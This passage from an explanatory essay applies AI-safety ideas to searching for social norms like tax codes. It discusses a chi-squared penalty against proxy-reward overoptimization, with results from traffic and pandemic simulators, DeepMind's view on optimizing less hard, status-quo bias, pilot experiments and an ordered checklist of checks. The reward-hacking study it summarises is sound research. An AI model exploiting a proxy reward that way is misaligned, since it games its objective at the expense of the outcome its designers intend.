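where $\mu$ is how often the new policy leads to a given situation and action, $\mu_0$ is how often the base policy does, and the average is over what happens under the new policy. A situation that goes from 1% of the time to 10% adds 0.9 to $\chi^2$. One that goes from 0.01% to 10% adds about 100. The penalty therefore tolerates more of what already happens fairly often, but is very heavy for things that almost never happen.

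The theory also gives $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy. A proxy more strongly correlated with true reward therefore needs a smaller penalty. With this value of $\lambda$, any policy that scores higher than the base policy on the penalized objective also has a higher true reward. There may be no such policy, in which case the method only keeps true reward from falling.

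The researchers tested the penalty in the traffic and pandemic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. Higher numbers are better.

| Policy | True reward in traffic (thousands) | True reward in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, the penalized policy achieved 84% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, and the best variant of the penalty achieved 21%. The base policy in the pandemic task imitated hand-written rules and strategies that real governments had used, and most of the possible improvement apparently required a quite different approach.

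These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a real designer can't see. In traffic, setting $\lambda$ to a quarter of the best value gave a true reward of about −54 thousand, nearly as bad as using no penalty.

A norm designer could estimate $r$ by asking people to judge outcomes that already occur under the current norm, but would have to calculate $\mu$ with the simulator. If the simulator leaves out evasion, evasion won't show up as an unfamiliar outcome, so the penalty protects mainly against proxy error and much less against the reality gap.

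Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of the more general idea of optimizing less hard. It argues that this restricts all of an AI agent's planning and would reduce performance significantly, so the method is probably not worth using. The case for it is stronger in norm searches. An AI agent needs its planning ability for every task, while a tax code found by a weaker search may lose only a few hundredths of a simulated score, some of which never reflected a real benefit.

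### Does caution protect an unjust status quo?

All these limits treat existing practice as safe, and for some people it isn't. If a country's tax codes have always kept one group poor, a large rise in that group's wealth is an unfamiliar outcome, so the penalty will count against any code that achieves it. The quantilizer's guarantee has the same flaw, because limiting expected harm to ten times that of current practice gives little protection to people whom current practice already harms badly. A search that had to stay close to existing rules might also have kept the old lung allocation districts, which took a court order to end.

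One reply is that the limit applies only to what a search may recommend based on a simulation. A legislature that has other reasons for a radical reform, such as a court ruling or the testimony of those harmed, can still enact it. The designer can also choose a better reference point than the local status quo, such as the tax codes of more equal countries, and move it after each reform that works.

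This answers the objection where comparable societies have already tried something fairer, but it is less convincing where none has. Reform in small steps then means years of delay, and the people harmed by the delay are usually not the ones who chose it. The designer should at least report how well the best code outside the limit scored, so that the public can see what it may be losing through caution.

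### Pilots, reviews and retraining

Data from people living under a new norm can expose all three errors if someone also asks those people whether the outcome is good. Even one new observation can greatly improve a bad simulator.

In the single-tax example, suppose the designer tries a rate of 0.5 in a pilot region and finds a tax base of 0.707, not the 0.837 that the naive simulator predicted. The designer doesn't know the true formula, so they draw a straight line through the two known points. The new simulator recommends a rate of 0.80, which is too high but raises 0.36, whereas the original recommendation of 100% raised nothing. If the designer then tries 0.80 and redraws the line through the two latest points, the recommendation becomes 0.66, almost exactly the true optimum. The simulator still has the wrong formula, but it is now accurate around the rates the designer is considering.

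Human experiments give some support to retraining. Koster and colleagues' first planner only matched their simple rule, but their retrained planner earned more than the rule did. The later comparison also had more participants, however, so it could detect a smaller difference.

Data from the current norm alone may not be enough to correct a simulator. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator whose simulator was once accurate but may now be out of date. A shop that keeps ordering the same stock and selling out never learns whether a larger order would also have sold. Similarly, a government that always taxes at 30% never learns how people would respond to 40%, however often it updates its simulator.

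Parikh and colleagues compare doing nothing, updating from ordinary data, trying new actions everywhere, and running a randomized experiment on a sample for a fixed period. If nothing has changed, no strategy beats doing nothing. In their simulation of vending machines, updating from ordinary data worked best when mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines. When demand had shifted at many, experiments usually worked better. Trying new actions everywhere puts no limit on losses and can end in bankruptcy, so experiments are preferable when a bad action could do serious damage and the world may not have changed at all. Most norms meet these conditions, since a nationwide mistake does a lot of harm. However, they use the simulator itself to calculate how much an experiment is allowed to lose, so a bad simulator may also make a pilot look safer than it is.

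Piloting norms raises problems that piloting vending machines doesn't. Lucas argued that people who know a tax will last a year may respond differently than they would to a permanent one. Rich residents can move out of a pilot region more easily than out of a country. A successful pilot may also not generalize, as happened with the San Jose job training. Piloting five codes and adopting the one that performs best also reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

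Staged adoption helps test whether a norm generalizes, because each stage adds new kinds of places and people while the norm is still easy to reverse. A review date helps only if officials decide in advance what they will measure and for which groups. The lung committee noticed the shortfall for type O patients because it had already planned to measure results by blood type.

### An order of checks for the tax model

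It makes sense to do the checks that take the least work first, because each can rule out a code before the next check is needed. Montes and Sierra's equality code, which scored 0.95, is a convenient example.

1. Check that the code obeys the stated limits and that every stage of the search uses one shared function for the score, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The published code has a catch rate under 50% and shares that add up to 100%.
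2. Re-score the 20 best codes, the current code and the do-nothing code with 50,000 fresh runs each. The equality code's lead over doing nothing is far too large to be luck, so it would pass.
3. Grade the finalists on measures that the search didn't use, including fairness, average wealth, the wealth of the poorest fifth, and equality at every step. The equality code fails here if fairness matters to the designer, who can then change the objective and search again.
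4. Vary the number of evaders, the growth of the common fund and the starting wealth, and record which code wins each time. If the winner changes with the number of evaders, the designer needs a real estimate of evasion before going further.
5. Test the survivors in a simulator that another team has built and the search has never used. Its agents should be able to work less, hide money, leave, and start or stop evading. Drop any code that does worse there than the current one.
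6. Compare each survivor with taxes that countries have actually levied. The equality code takes about a quarter of everyone's wealth at every step, while real wealth taxes usually take a few percent a year at most. A designer should prefer a code within the known range unless there is evidence from outside the simulator for going beyond it.
7. Try the chosen code in randomly selected towns, with a fixed end date and a published list of results that would stop the trial. Measure evasion, work and migration as well as equality, and ask residents whether they consider the outcome fair. Then refit the simulator and repeat the search close to the code that the towns have tried.
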